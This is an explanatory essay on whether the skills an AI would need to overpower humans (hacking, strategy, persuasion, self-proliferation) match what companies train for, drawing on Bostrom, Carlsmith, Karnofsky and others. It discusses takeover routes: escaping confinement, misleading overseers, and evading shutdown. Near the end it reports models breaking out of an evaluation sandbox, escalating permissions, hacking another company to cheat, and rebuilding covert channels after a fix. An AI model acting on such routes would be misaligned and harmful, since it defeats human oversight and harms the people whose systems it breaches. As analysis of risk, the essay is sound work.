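# Whether the skills AI would need to overpower humans are close to the skills companies train for

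## What overpowering humans would take, and how companies choose what to train

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain irreversible control over people and resources. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could overpower humans if it tried, and about whether any system would try. One argument about the first question is that the necessary skills, such as strategic planning, coding and hacking, are largely the ones AI companies already train for, because customers pay for them. If so, systems able to take control would arrive as a side effect of ordinary product development. Judging that argument requires knowing which skills a takeover would require and how companies choose which skills to train.

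### Takeover, capability and propensity

Regulators more often speak of "loss of control", which also covers milder cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for any situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also describes grading these situations by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. Takeover is at the extreme of both scales. It is also an active loss of control, because the systems work against human oversight. Loss of control can be passive too, when people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until oversight becomes impractical.

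In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets the threshold for overpowering humans at permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity. He defines power loosely as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money and computing hardware are examples.

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is how likely the system is to use that skill in a harmful way. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate tests for each, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the skills that could undermine human control from "how often and why" systems use them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers adds affordances, roughly the tools and access a model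 has. A model can have a harmful capability without the propensity to use it, or the propensity without the capability. One model might be able to write excellent blackmail letters but never do so, while another might try to copy itself to an outside server at every opportunity and fail each time because it lacks the skill.

The argument about overlapping skills concerns only capability. Even if it is correct, the risk could be small if capable systems had no inclination to seize power. Published lists do not always separate capabilities from inclinations. The eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assess include persuasion, which is a skill, and self-preservation, which is mostly an inclination.

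### Three lists of the skills required

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential early list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets out six "superpowers" and what a system bent on control would use them for:

- intelligence amplification, to improve itself;
- strategising, to reach distant goals over opposition;
- social manipulation, to win support and escape confinement;
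- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, to create military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, to earn money for the rest.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. But a system might not need all six superpowers at the start, since one that was strong in AI research could use that to build the others.

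Carlsmith describes three properties that a system must have together. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective. Strategic awareness means that this model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining or keeping power. For example, the system could predict about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off.

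These conditions exclude many systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves, but it models only the game. Writing a good business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner, because the model does not use the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith concedes that some systems meeting all three conditions might still pose little threat, even in aggregate. But he expects strong incentives to build such systems, chiefly because planning and awareness are useful.

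Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, with both human misuse and AI takeover in mind. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether it is being trained, tested or used. Another, self-proliferation, covers a model's ability to break out of its computing environment, earn money, rent machines and run many other AI systems on them.

| Skill | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues |
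|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence |
| Planning against opposition | Strategising | Military and political strategy; agentic planning | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception |
| Science and technology | Technology research | Scientific research; engineering | Weapons acquisition |
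| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | Within research and engineering | AI development |
| Earning money | Economic productivity | Business strategy | Within self-proliferation |
| Understanding its own position | Not listed | Strategic awareness | Situational awareness |
| Escaping and spreading | A use of hacking and manipulation | Not listed | Self-proliferation |

Hacking, strategy, persuasion and some form of research appear in all three. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Carlsmith cites Bostrom, Shevlane and colleagues cite Carlsmith, and all of them had to think through how a takeover might go without past cases to study. Shevlane and colleagues also left out generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they thought these could be relevant. Companies train those skills heavily, so counting matches against only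 the nine skills they listed would understate the overlap.

Different kinds of takeover would also need different skills. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks test results for eight of the nine capabilities (it omits deception), matches four scenarios with the skills involved. It lists only AI development for a takeover by self-improvement, and long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy, but not hacking, for one in which AI systems in powerful positions collude. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, divides strategy itself into several skills, including predicting how individuals and groups will behave and persuading them.

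An AI system can be good at something on one of these lists without being dangerous. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". In Musheno's account, a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor once that actor has enough expertise, money, infrastructure, access and people, and AI can supply some of what is missing. In a takeover the actor is the AI system itself, so the test is whether a new skill removes something that was holding the system back. Getting better at chess doesn't, but getting better at finding software flaws might, if the system needs those flaws to reach machines its owner never meant it to reach.

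### How a model acquires skills

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines the stages in which companies build general-purpose AI models. Such a model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months, billions or trillions of examples, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers choose and filter the text, but they do not pick out skills one at a time. A model that predicts legal contracts, chess commentary and security manuals well has learned something about all three.

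Post-training then shapes this base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples from the field in which they want it to improve. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Either people or a program can judge which attempts are better. Using a program to check the results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it suits work such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from larger models alone. Developers' choices about which skills to train therefore matter more than they did.

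Much of this practice takes place in training environments, which are sets of tasks with tools and a grader. The software puts a simulated computer into a fixed starting state and gives the model an instruction. The model issues a command, sees the result and issues another, until it submits its work or runs out of turns. The grader then returns a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes an environment of business tasks, shows how the number changes the model. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and a method called group relative policy optimisation compares them with one another. In its simplest form, the credit for attempt *i* is

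credit(*i*) = reward(*i*) − average reward of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model must therefore succeed occasionally before this kind of practice can help it, which is why the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) lists basic task-relevant behaviour in the starting model among the preconditions for reinforcement learning.

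### Why bug-fixing gets an environment

Fixing software bugs suits this method unusually well because programmers have already done most of the preparation. Public software projects keep records in which one person reports a fault, another submits a repair, and automatic tests confirm that the repair works. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how to turn such a record into a task with four parts: the code as it stood before the repair, an instruction, a sealed-off computer for running the tests, and a verifier that checks whether the model succeeded. A language model writes the instruction, and a second pass removes any hints of the solution that leaked from the real repair.

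The grader needs checking too. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training models to operate graphical interfaces, requires at minimum that the untouched starting state earn nothing and a correctly completed one earn the full reward. *Terminal-World* (2026) likewise requires every test to fail before the model has done anything. Otherwise a model could earn rewards for doing nothing. A grader that passes these checks may still miss part of what the instruction asked for.

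Once companies have this machinery, they can scale it up. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the Chinese language model of the same name, describes more than 10,000 checkable environments that its developers built from real software projects in nine programming languages.

Companies seem to choose skills that are both easy to grade and commercially valuable. A program can score a chess game perfectly, but few businesses would pay for a language model because it plays chess. Diplomatic judgement would find buyers, but no program can grade it. Bug-fixing meets both conditions, and the other environments that developers describe also resemble paid work, such as using office software, completing business tasks and handling email. Musheno observes that training disproportionately favours skills that are easy to validate. The role of commercial value is more of an inference, since developers seldom explain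 their choice of tasks and the public knows little about how companies build the most advanced models.

The set of skills that meet both conditions is also growing. *AutoGym* (2026) identifies environments, rather than the learning algorithm, as the current bottleneck in training agents, and several groups are working to make them cheaper. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports generating 1,040 environments for 80 dollars in model fees, or about 8 cents each, where a person would need hours per task. That figure doesn't measure quality, and *AutoGym* warns that tasks a model writes in a single pass are often hard only on the surface. Other researchers are extending what graders can judge. Corecraft rewards models using checklists written by experts, and *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies hidden graders to the look of web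 pages, which until recently seemed to require human judgment.

### How a dangerous skill can relate to training

Training on one kind of task sometimes improves performance on another, which is called transfer. A skill that improves without anyone training for it directly is a by-product skill. To test for transfer, the Corecraft team trained a model on 1,000 tasks, then tested it on 150 held-back tasks from the same environment and on outside benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on which it had never trained. A gain on the outside benchmarks is transfer, while a gain on the held-back tasks shows only that the model has learned the environment. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers could produce dangerous skills without seeking them, and transfer is one way this could happen.

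Researchers use two summary measures to track progress across many tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs. A capability index is a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. The score is informative only to the extent that results in different fields rise together, which is also one of the assumptions behind the overlap argument.

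Some dangerous skills may be training targets, meaning skills a company sets out to teach. Hacking is a training target for any company that rewards a model for breaking into practice machines. Developers can target skills quite precisely. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model receives a description of one skill, examples of how another model fails at it and an account of correct behaviour, and has to write an environment that teaches that skill.

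Models may develop other skills by combining parts they were trained on. For example, a model can practise finding software flaws, doing paid online work and administering servers, which are all parts of self-proliferation, without being trained to self-proliferate. It is unclear whether a model that is competent at each part would be competent at the whole task. If a plan has ten steps and a model manages each of them 90% of the time, it completes the plan only about 35% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and that it cannot recover from them.

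Overpowering humans would also take skills that no model practises in training. Holding on to power against the resistance of a whole society is probably the clearest case. A training environment needs a starting state that the software can restore thousands of times, and a result that arrives soon enough to learn from. A struggle among governments over several years has neither, so any ability a model has here must come from pre-training and from transfer of skills it learned on other tasks.

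A single entry on the lists can fit all of these descriptions. Cyber-offence, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, includes finding flaws in programs, which is close to ordinary debugging. Writing code to exploit those flaws is a training target at any company that has built exercises for it. Staying hidden for weeks from human defenders who are actively looking may have no training environment.

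## The case that the skills are largely the same

Several writers have argued that ordinary product development will lead to systems able to take control, and they defend different parts of the case. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems could overpower humans if they had certain skills, such as hacking, strategy, persuasion and scientific research.
2. Customers will pay for those skills, or for the parts that make them up.
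3. Companies therefore train models in them, and the training works.
4. So systems able to overpower humans will arrive with the systems companies want to sell, or soon after them.

The lists by Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Shevlane and colleagues name skills that a takeover would probably require. Premise 1 goes further and treats those skills as enough for a takeover, which the conclusion depends on. A system might excel at everything on a list and still lack the machines, money or time it needs. Defenders of the premise reply that a skilled system could acquire these, for example by earning money and using it to rent machines.

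Premise 2 holds only if customers want the skills at the level a takeover would require. A shop that wants its website checked for flaws may be content with a model as good as an ordinary security consultant. There must also be no simpler substitute for those skills. The research group AI Impacts includes this condition in its own version of the argument, claiming that some goal-directed behaviour is likely to be worth creating, in the sense that systems without goals could not replace it.

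Premise 3 depends on practice tasks that someone can grade, and the range of such tasks has widened. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, developers began with mathematics problems, which are easy to grade, and have since moved into fields such as healthcare and financial modelling. Long tasks are harder to train on. Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, argues that they help only if the model's decisions have consequences, someone can verify the outcome and the model can learn from the reward. Long tasks also slow training. A thousand rounds of practice, each building on the last, would take about six weeks with one-hour tasks but 83 years with one-month tasks, however many attempts a company runs in parallel.

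Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a model with every part of a skill has the whole skill.

### Why customers might want systems that plan

Carlsmith defends part of premise 2. He assumes that companies have strong incentives to automate powerful work such as research and engineering, and asks whether they would also have reason to build systems with his other two properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They might not, since many tasks, such as translating text or classifying proteins, seem to need neither property. Specialised systems can also have advantages over general ones, and may have less need to plan. Developers might also avoid planning systems because of the risks, or because such systems could deserve moral concern.

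He nevertheless gives three reasons to expect them, and puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning is a general way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar setting that allows little trial and error, as when selling a new product or running a scientific experiment. Strategic awareness helps a system understand what is going on around it, deal with people and other systems, and notice its options. A company that wants help against its competitors, or an army against an enemy, will want a system that can recognise and use sources of power. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

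Carlsmith's second reason is that, with the techniques available, building systems that plan may be the most efficient way to get something else developers want. If flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, carpenters have a reason to make flammable tables even when their customers only want tables. Similarly, most useful tasks may have little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them could be to train one system with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each task. He also points out that training a system on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its own strategic situation.

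Planning might also appear as a by-product. A model trained only to predict text could learn to plan internally, because planning helps it predict, and its developers might be unable to tell. A system might work out something strategically important from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it. Several simple systems, once connected, could behave like a planner even though nobody designed them to.

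Carlsmith is cautious about this argument because he thinks people have quite a poor record when they claim that a machine would need some ability just because humans use it for the same task. For example, the self-driving cars that existed in 2021 had little broad understanding of their surroundings, though one might have expected them to need it. A company could also divide a chief executive's planning among simpler systems, none of which would pursue earnings by itself. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would break the plan into tasks.

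A system that divides the work like this can still plan as a whole, so the division matters less for capability than it may seem. The advantage of dividing the work is that humans can do or check some of the steps. Carlsmith suspects this advantage would erode, because humans would slow down an otherwise automated system and companies would be under pressure to remove them.

Developments since 2021 mostly support the point about usefulness. At the time, Carlsmith thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and that this might indicate which kinds of system would matter economically. That evidence is now weak. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects statements from OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google presenting agents as their next product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce"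 that year. Such announcements are partly marketing, and they are better evidence of what companies are trying to build than of what their systems can do, but premise 2 is about what companies are trying to build.

They are weaker evidence about the rest of the list. Carlsmith assumes there are incentives for powerful skills in general, so in his chapter he does not separately argue that customers want skills like hacking or manipulation at a level that would threaten a state.

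### Human-level skill in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that a takeover would not require skill at the level of Bostrom's superpowers, which exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. If it did, a company could sell very useful systems for years without coming near that level, because most customers need far less. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. One such system would be no great threat. But training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company able to train the system could also run an enormous number of copies.

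His estimate uses two figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which reasons from the computing power of the human brain. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

copies running for a year = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and around 6% of the world's working-age population.

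The result is in copy-years of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how fast the company's machines are. If training took three months, the company could run about 1.3 billion copies at once for another three months. If training took two years, it could run about 160 million at once.

The amounts of computation needed to train the system and to run it are both very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running it is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same amount of training computation, the number of copies the company could run falls to 32 million. It would fall further if the system needed much more computation to reach human-level performance, as recent models increasingly do. If each copy needed 10¹⁶ operations per second, the company could run about 3.2 million, still more than the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves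 but no longer comparable with the human population.

The more computation it takes to train the first such system, the more copies its developer can run afterwards. Karnofsky chose a fairly low figure for training computation because he imagined the system arriving early, around 2036. He says that Cotra's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his.

He expects the number of copies to grow from there. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more hardware, and they can research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Humans would do much of the copying themselves because it would be profitable. If so, ordinary business would also produce large numbers of copies.

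People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky thinks this would make a takeover harder but would probably not prevent it, since the systems might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or take over a company's machines while appearing to do their normal work. Coordination and concealment matter most when many copies are already running. If humans kept the number of copies small, a single system would depend heavily on hacking, because it would first have to break into enough computers to make copies of itself.

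The numbers matter to the overlap argument mainly because they lower the standard that premise 1 sets. A system that could do all remote work would probably be the most valuable product any AI company could sell, and according to Karnofsky it would also be enough for a takeover.

However, numbers cannot make up for a skill that every copy lacks. If an AI is an excellent programmer but cannot tell when a person is lying, a hundred million copies of it would all be vulnerable to the same lie. Large human organisations get some protection from having members with different strengths, and identical copies would have less of that protection. Companies could also find plenty of buyers for a system that does nine-tenths of remote work. If the missing tenth included judging opponents, the estimate would be weak evidence of whether the copies could win.

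### Steering around obstacles

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that success at hard, long tasks takes a single general ability rather than a set of separate skills, and that the same ability would make an AI system dangerous.

*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, builds its argument up from simple cases. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever because it can't predict results or learn from them. The digger wasp is a little more flexible. It drags a cricket to its burrow, goes inside to check for problems, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, one wasp dragged it back and repeated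 the check, and it did this forty times. A wasp from another colony dropped the check after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept favouring animals with general strategies because those strategies work against a wider range of obstacles, and they expect AI training to favour such strategies for the same reason. For example, a driver who has learned the street map can work out a new route between two places, which a driver who has only memorised a series of turns cannot do.

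Soares argues in a forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023), that because the world is large and full of surprises, a system that completes a long project must repeatedly notice that something has gone wrong, understand it and find another way to the same target. He calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to describe how the system acts without implying that it has feelings. A system that has become very good at this has a general ability to remove obstacles, and owners who try to shut it down are another obstacle. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes solving problems over long periods as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.

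The word "wanting" combines a skill with an inclination. Whether a system would treat its owners as an obstacle depends on its inclinations. The claim about capability is only that the skill that gets a system past a broken tool would also get it past a person. To support this claim, Yudkowsky and Soares separate skill from aim in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and that an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will go. They add that a company could not avoid the problem by selling only predictions, because predicting the physical world well may require a system to design experiments and to change course halfway through if it discovers that it needs stronger magnets.

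One example used by proponents of this claim counts against its broadest form. The chess program Stockfish reaches checkmate whatever its opponent tries, so it is extremely good at getting around obstacles, including ones an intelligent opponent creates, but only on a chessboard. Being good at getting past some obstacles therefore doesn't imply being good at getting past all kinds. How general the ability becomes must depend on how varied the training is and how far skills transfer beyond it.

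It is also unclear how much long-term planning a model would have to do itself. Suppose a company wants a system that can carry out six-month projects. It might train a model on one-hour pieces of work and have experts rate how promising each piece looks for the whole project. The finished system could complete long projects even though much of its sense of what helps in the long run came from the raters. Its planning would then be unlikely to get far beyond what the raters could recognise as good. That limit would be somewhat reassuring if a takeover required superhuman strategy, but much less so if Karnofsky is right that human-level skill is enough.

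### Matching skills with products

The table below pairs each skill with a product that uses it. The last column compares what graders can check with what a takeover would require. This comparison is a rough judgement based on descriptions of the tasks, not on tests of whether the skills transfer.

| Skill | Product that sells it | How developers can grade it | Use in a takeover | What the two share |
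|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Security testing | Whether the model got into a practice machine | Seizing servers, money and equipment | Most of the skill, except staying hidden |
| Planning | Agents that carry out software projects | Whether the program passes its tests | Defeating people who are trying to stop the plan | Name only |
| Influencing people | Customer service and sales | Customers' ratings, or sales made | Recruiting allies and misleading overseers | Some parts |
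| Science and technology | Research assistants | Checkable answers, or experts' checklists | Developing weapons and military equipment | Some parts; physical experiments are slow to grade |
| Improving AI | Coding agents for AI developers | Whether the new model scores better or runs faster | Running more copies and gaining missing skills | Most of the skill |
| Earning money | Trading and business agents | Profit, real or simulated | Renting servers and buying property | Most of the skill |
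| Understanding its own position | Agents that keep track of their tools and permissions | Indirectly, through success at tasks | Predicting how humans would respond to a bid for power | Name only |
| Escaping and spreading | Server administration | Whether the servers run correctly | Keeping copies running where humans cannot stop them | Some parts |

Planning is the best example of how a shared name can hide differences between skills. An agent working on a software project has to put steps in order, keep track of what it has finished and recover when something fails. Its obstacles, such as missing files and failing tests, don't change in response to its plan. People who suspect a system, however, may watch it secretly, give it false information or change their defences once they see what it is doing. A plan against them has to allow for what they believe and what they think the system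 believes.

A lesson from training agents to use ordinary software has the same limit. *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* gives the example of a menu that appears to have changed before the underlying system has registered the change. A good agent learns to check the actual record instead of trusting the screen, which is useful practice at not taking appearances for granted. But the screen in this example is misleading only because the system is slow, whereas someone investigating a rogue AI system might try to deceive it.

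The other "name only" row is similar. An agent that knows which files it may edit understands its position in one narrow sense, but this is very different from knowing which officials could order its shutdown, how quickly they could act and what would make them hesitate.

For the products in the "most of the skill" rows, the commercial task already includes the difficult part of the dangerous one. A security tester actually breaks into a machine, and the owner's permission makes the work legal but no easier. A trading agent has to make money while other traders adapt to it.

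### From shared parts to the whole skill

Premise 1 is about whole skills, but premises 2 and 3 are most clearly true of their parts. The argument switches from whole skills to parts with the phrase "or for the parts that make them up". For example, companies sell the skills that make up self-proliferation, but not self-proliferation itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a long task consists of putting parts together despite surprises, so combining parts is not an extra skill that someone would have to train separately. Even a modest ability to recover from failures can make a long plan much more reliable. A ten-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds only about 35% of the time. If the system notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90% of the time.

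But this depends on failures doing little harm. When a programming agent fails a test, it can simply try again. A failed attempt to bribe an official or break into a guarded network may alert the defenders and end the whole plan. If three of the ten steps can't be retried, the chance of success falls from 90% to about 68%, and it falls further if one failure makes later steps harder. Practice on commercial tasks may even teach the wrong habit, because it rewards a system for trying things and seeing what happens.

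A little direct evidence suggests that long tasks depend on shared underlying abilities. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 conference paper, proposes persistence, dexterity and adaptability as such abilities and tests them with simple generated tasks. Models' scores on one test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. This is weak support for the view that solving long tasks takes something general, because more advanced models tend to do better at almost everything. Their scores would rise together even if adaptability contributed nothing to fixing software. The paper also describes its results as preliminary. SWE-bench has no opponent, so the result doesn't bear on the rows where the skills share only a name.

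Carlsmith's chapter suggests a different reply, that customers want some of the whole skills too. Businesses have competitors and armies have enemies, so an AI that can plan against an opponent would find buyers as surely as one that can plan a software project. This seems right, and it means the table partly reflects what companies sell today. The difficulty then moves from premise 2 to premise 3, because there are few good graders for strategy.

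Companies might try to get round this by rewarding final results. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagines them asking AI systems to design a car that outsells existing ones, or to find a profitable trading strategy. The results are mixed at first, so the companies train the systems further on whatever worked. A system trained this way would practise the whole skill, including the parts nobody had thought to list. The trading example is plausible because trading results come quickly, but a new car takes years to design and sell, which is too slow for the many rounds of practice this kind of training needs.

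Training on simulated contests would be faster, because a program can easily tell which side won a war game and two copies of a model can play each other thousands of times a day. Carlsmith mentions such training, with several systems learning in the same environment, as one way planners might come about. But skill in a contest can be limited to that contest, as Stockfish's is to chess. For the argument to hold, much of the skill learned in simulation would have to carry over to a struggle with real people.

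People who think the skills are largely the same accept that the first AI systems able to do most commercial work might lack some of the skills needed for a takeover. But they argue that systems that were also good at AI research could soon help build successors with the missing skills.

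## The case that the skills differ, and that skill alone does not give power

Critics raise two independent objections to the overlap argument. Some argue that AI systems become good only at what they practise, so training on commercial work would not produce the skills a takeover needs. Others grant that it would, but argue that skills would not be enough, because power also depends on machines, money, factories and people's cooperation.

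### Models become good at what they practise

AI companies increasingly hope that systems able to do AI research will soon produce successors better than humans at everything. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this will not happen quickly. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects that AI systems doing research while confined to a data centre would raise their successors' test scores, but that the gains would not carry over to the world outside.

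Reed first points out that AI models' abilities are uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law, and still lose at tic-tac-toe. If one general ability lay behind every skill, the skills should improve more evenly. He thinks the unevenness reflects what each model has had the chance to practise. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. It describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. That would be an odd thing to pay for if training on one task reliably improved the others.

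This evidence is suggestive, but a company might buy targeted practice simply because it works faster than waiting for transfer. Particular failures also go out of date quickly, so they are weak evidence of how uneven later models will be. Experiments that measure transfer directly are better evidence.

Reed's argument about data is stronger. For most tasks, he says, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the task. Programming is the exception, because the code people post online is the work itself. Learning most other jobs from text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Reed guesses that without the internet, the same progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks companies are in roughly that position for most other tasks.

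A common answer is that future models will learn much more from each example. Reed replies that even a thousandfold improvement wouldn't help without relevant examples. That seems right for a task like winning a knife fight, but it is less convincing for some of the skills on the takeover lists. Speeches, sales emails and negotiation transcripts are themselves examples of persuasion, just as code is an example of programming. By Reed's own standard, models should learn written persuasion fairly well, although these records often don't show whether anyone was persuaded.

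He also doubts that an isolated system could tell whether it was improving. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Software is unusually easy to check, so graders for other skills are likely to be worse. Suppose an AI that does AI research wants to know whether a new training method has made its successor better at becoming president of the United States. It can only test that ability, and a higher score might only mean that the successor has become better at the test.

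CSIS says AI is advancing fastest in hacking partly because training favors skills that are easy to check, and partly because hacking operations take place entirely on computers. This is a reason to expect AI to gain the skills on the takeover lists at different times, with hacking well ahead of political influence.

Reed's most speculative claim is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. He credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the idea that nobody can calculate in advance which product will sell, because buyers reveal what they want by buying. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and his opponents make it useless within about five minutes of play. He expects much the same to happen to an AI system fresh from a data centre.

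Reed's argument doesn't rule out superintelligence. He expects it to come from putting AI to work throughout the economy and learning from the results, which companies already want to do. This partly supports the claim that dangerous skills would come from selling products, though he predicts that they would come more slowly and more visibly. But deployment gives a system practice only at what its customers do. Millions of sales calls might teach it a lot about persuading buyers but very little about how a government would respond if AI systems seized a data centre.

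### Why a takeover would be hard to practise

A struggle for control of a society would be slow and impossible to restart, and it would produce too few successes for a model to learn from. If a model would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the other groups. Developers usually deal with this by rewarding progress along the way, but they would need to know which steps lead towards success, and there has been no AI takeover to learn this from.

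Real opponents also change in response to each attempt. A hacker who uses a software flaw may reveal it, and once the owner repairs it, the hacker faces a different system. A failed AI takeover that became public would probably lead to new laws, tighter security and less willingness to run the AI systems involved. Much of what the AI had learned would then be about defences that no longer existed.

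A simulation avoids these problems, but someone has to decide how the simulated people behave. If the simulated generals surrender too easily, the model will learn to rely on easy surrenders, and the grader will count this as skill.

Defenders of the overlap argument can reply that a simulation doesn't have to be right in every detail. Developers could make some simulated officials stubborn and others gullible, and reward only plans that work against many kinds of people. Language models, which have learned a lot about human behaviour from text, could play the officials. Reed's point about unknown preferences also matters less here than in business. A system trying to keep its servers running needs to know who can cut the power and how long the generators last, and those facts exist whether or not anyone has acted on them. Still, varying the simulation prepares a model only for the kinds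 of response its designers thought to include or the models playing the officials produce.

People can also do difficult things without practising the whole task first. Leaders of successful coups have rarely led one before. They have commanded troops, made bargains and judged who was loyal, and they combine these skills and adjust as events unfold. An AI system that could learn on the job as well as they do would not need to rehearse a takeover. Reed replies that researchers could develop such an ability only by testing it on a wide range of real problems, as evolution did. Commercial training already covers thousands of varied office and software tasks, but most have no opponent, so they may lack the kind of variety needed to develop this ability.

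Human defenders would lack practice too, since no government has fought off an AI takeover. The outcome would depend on which side was better prepared, and humans would have the advantage of long experience running the institutions that both sides were trying to control.

There is now some evidence that AI systems can combine separately useful skills outside training. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment. They used a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves greater permissions, moved from machine to machine and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. According to one timeline CSIS cites, models in training had been coordinating through shared infrastructure weeks earlier, after accidentally being given impossible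 tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days.

This is good evidence against the idea that models can manage each step of an operation but not the whole. It also involved a real company, and the agents got around a countermeasure. But every step took place on computers, where models have had the most practice. An operation that depended on hacking a network, winning over its staff and outlasting a political response would be a harder test of whether models can manage the whole.

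### A laboratory test of knowledge against results

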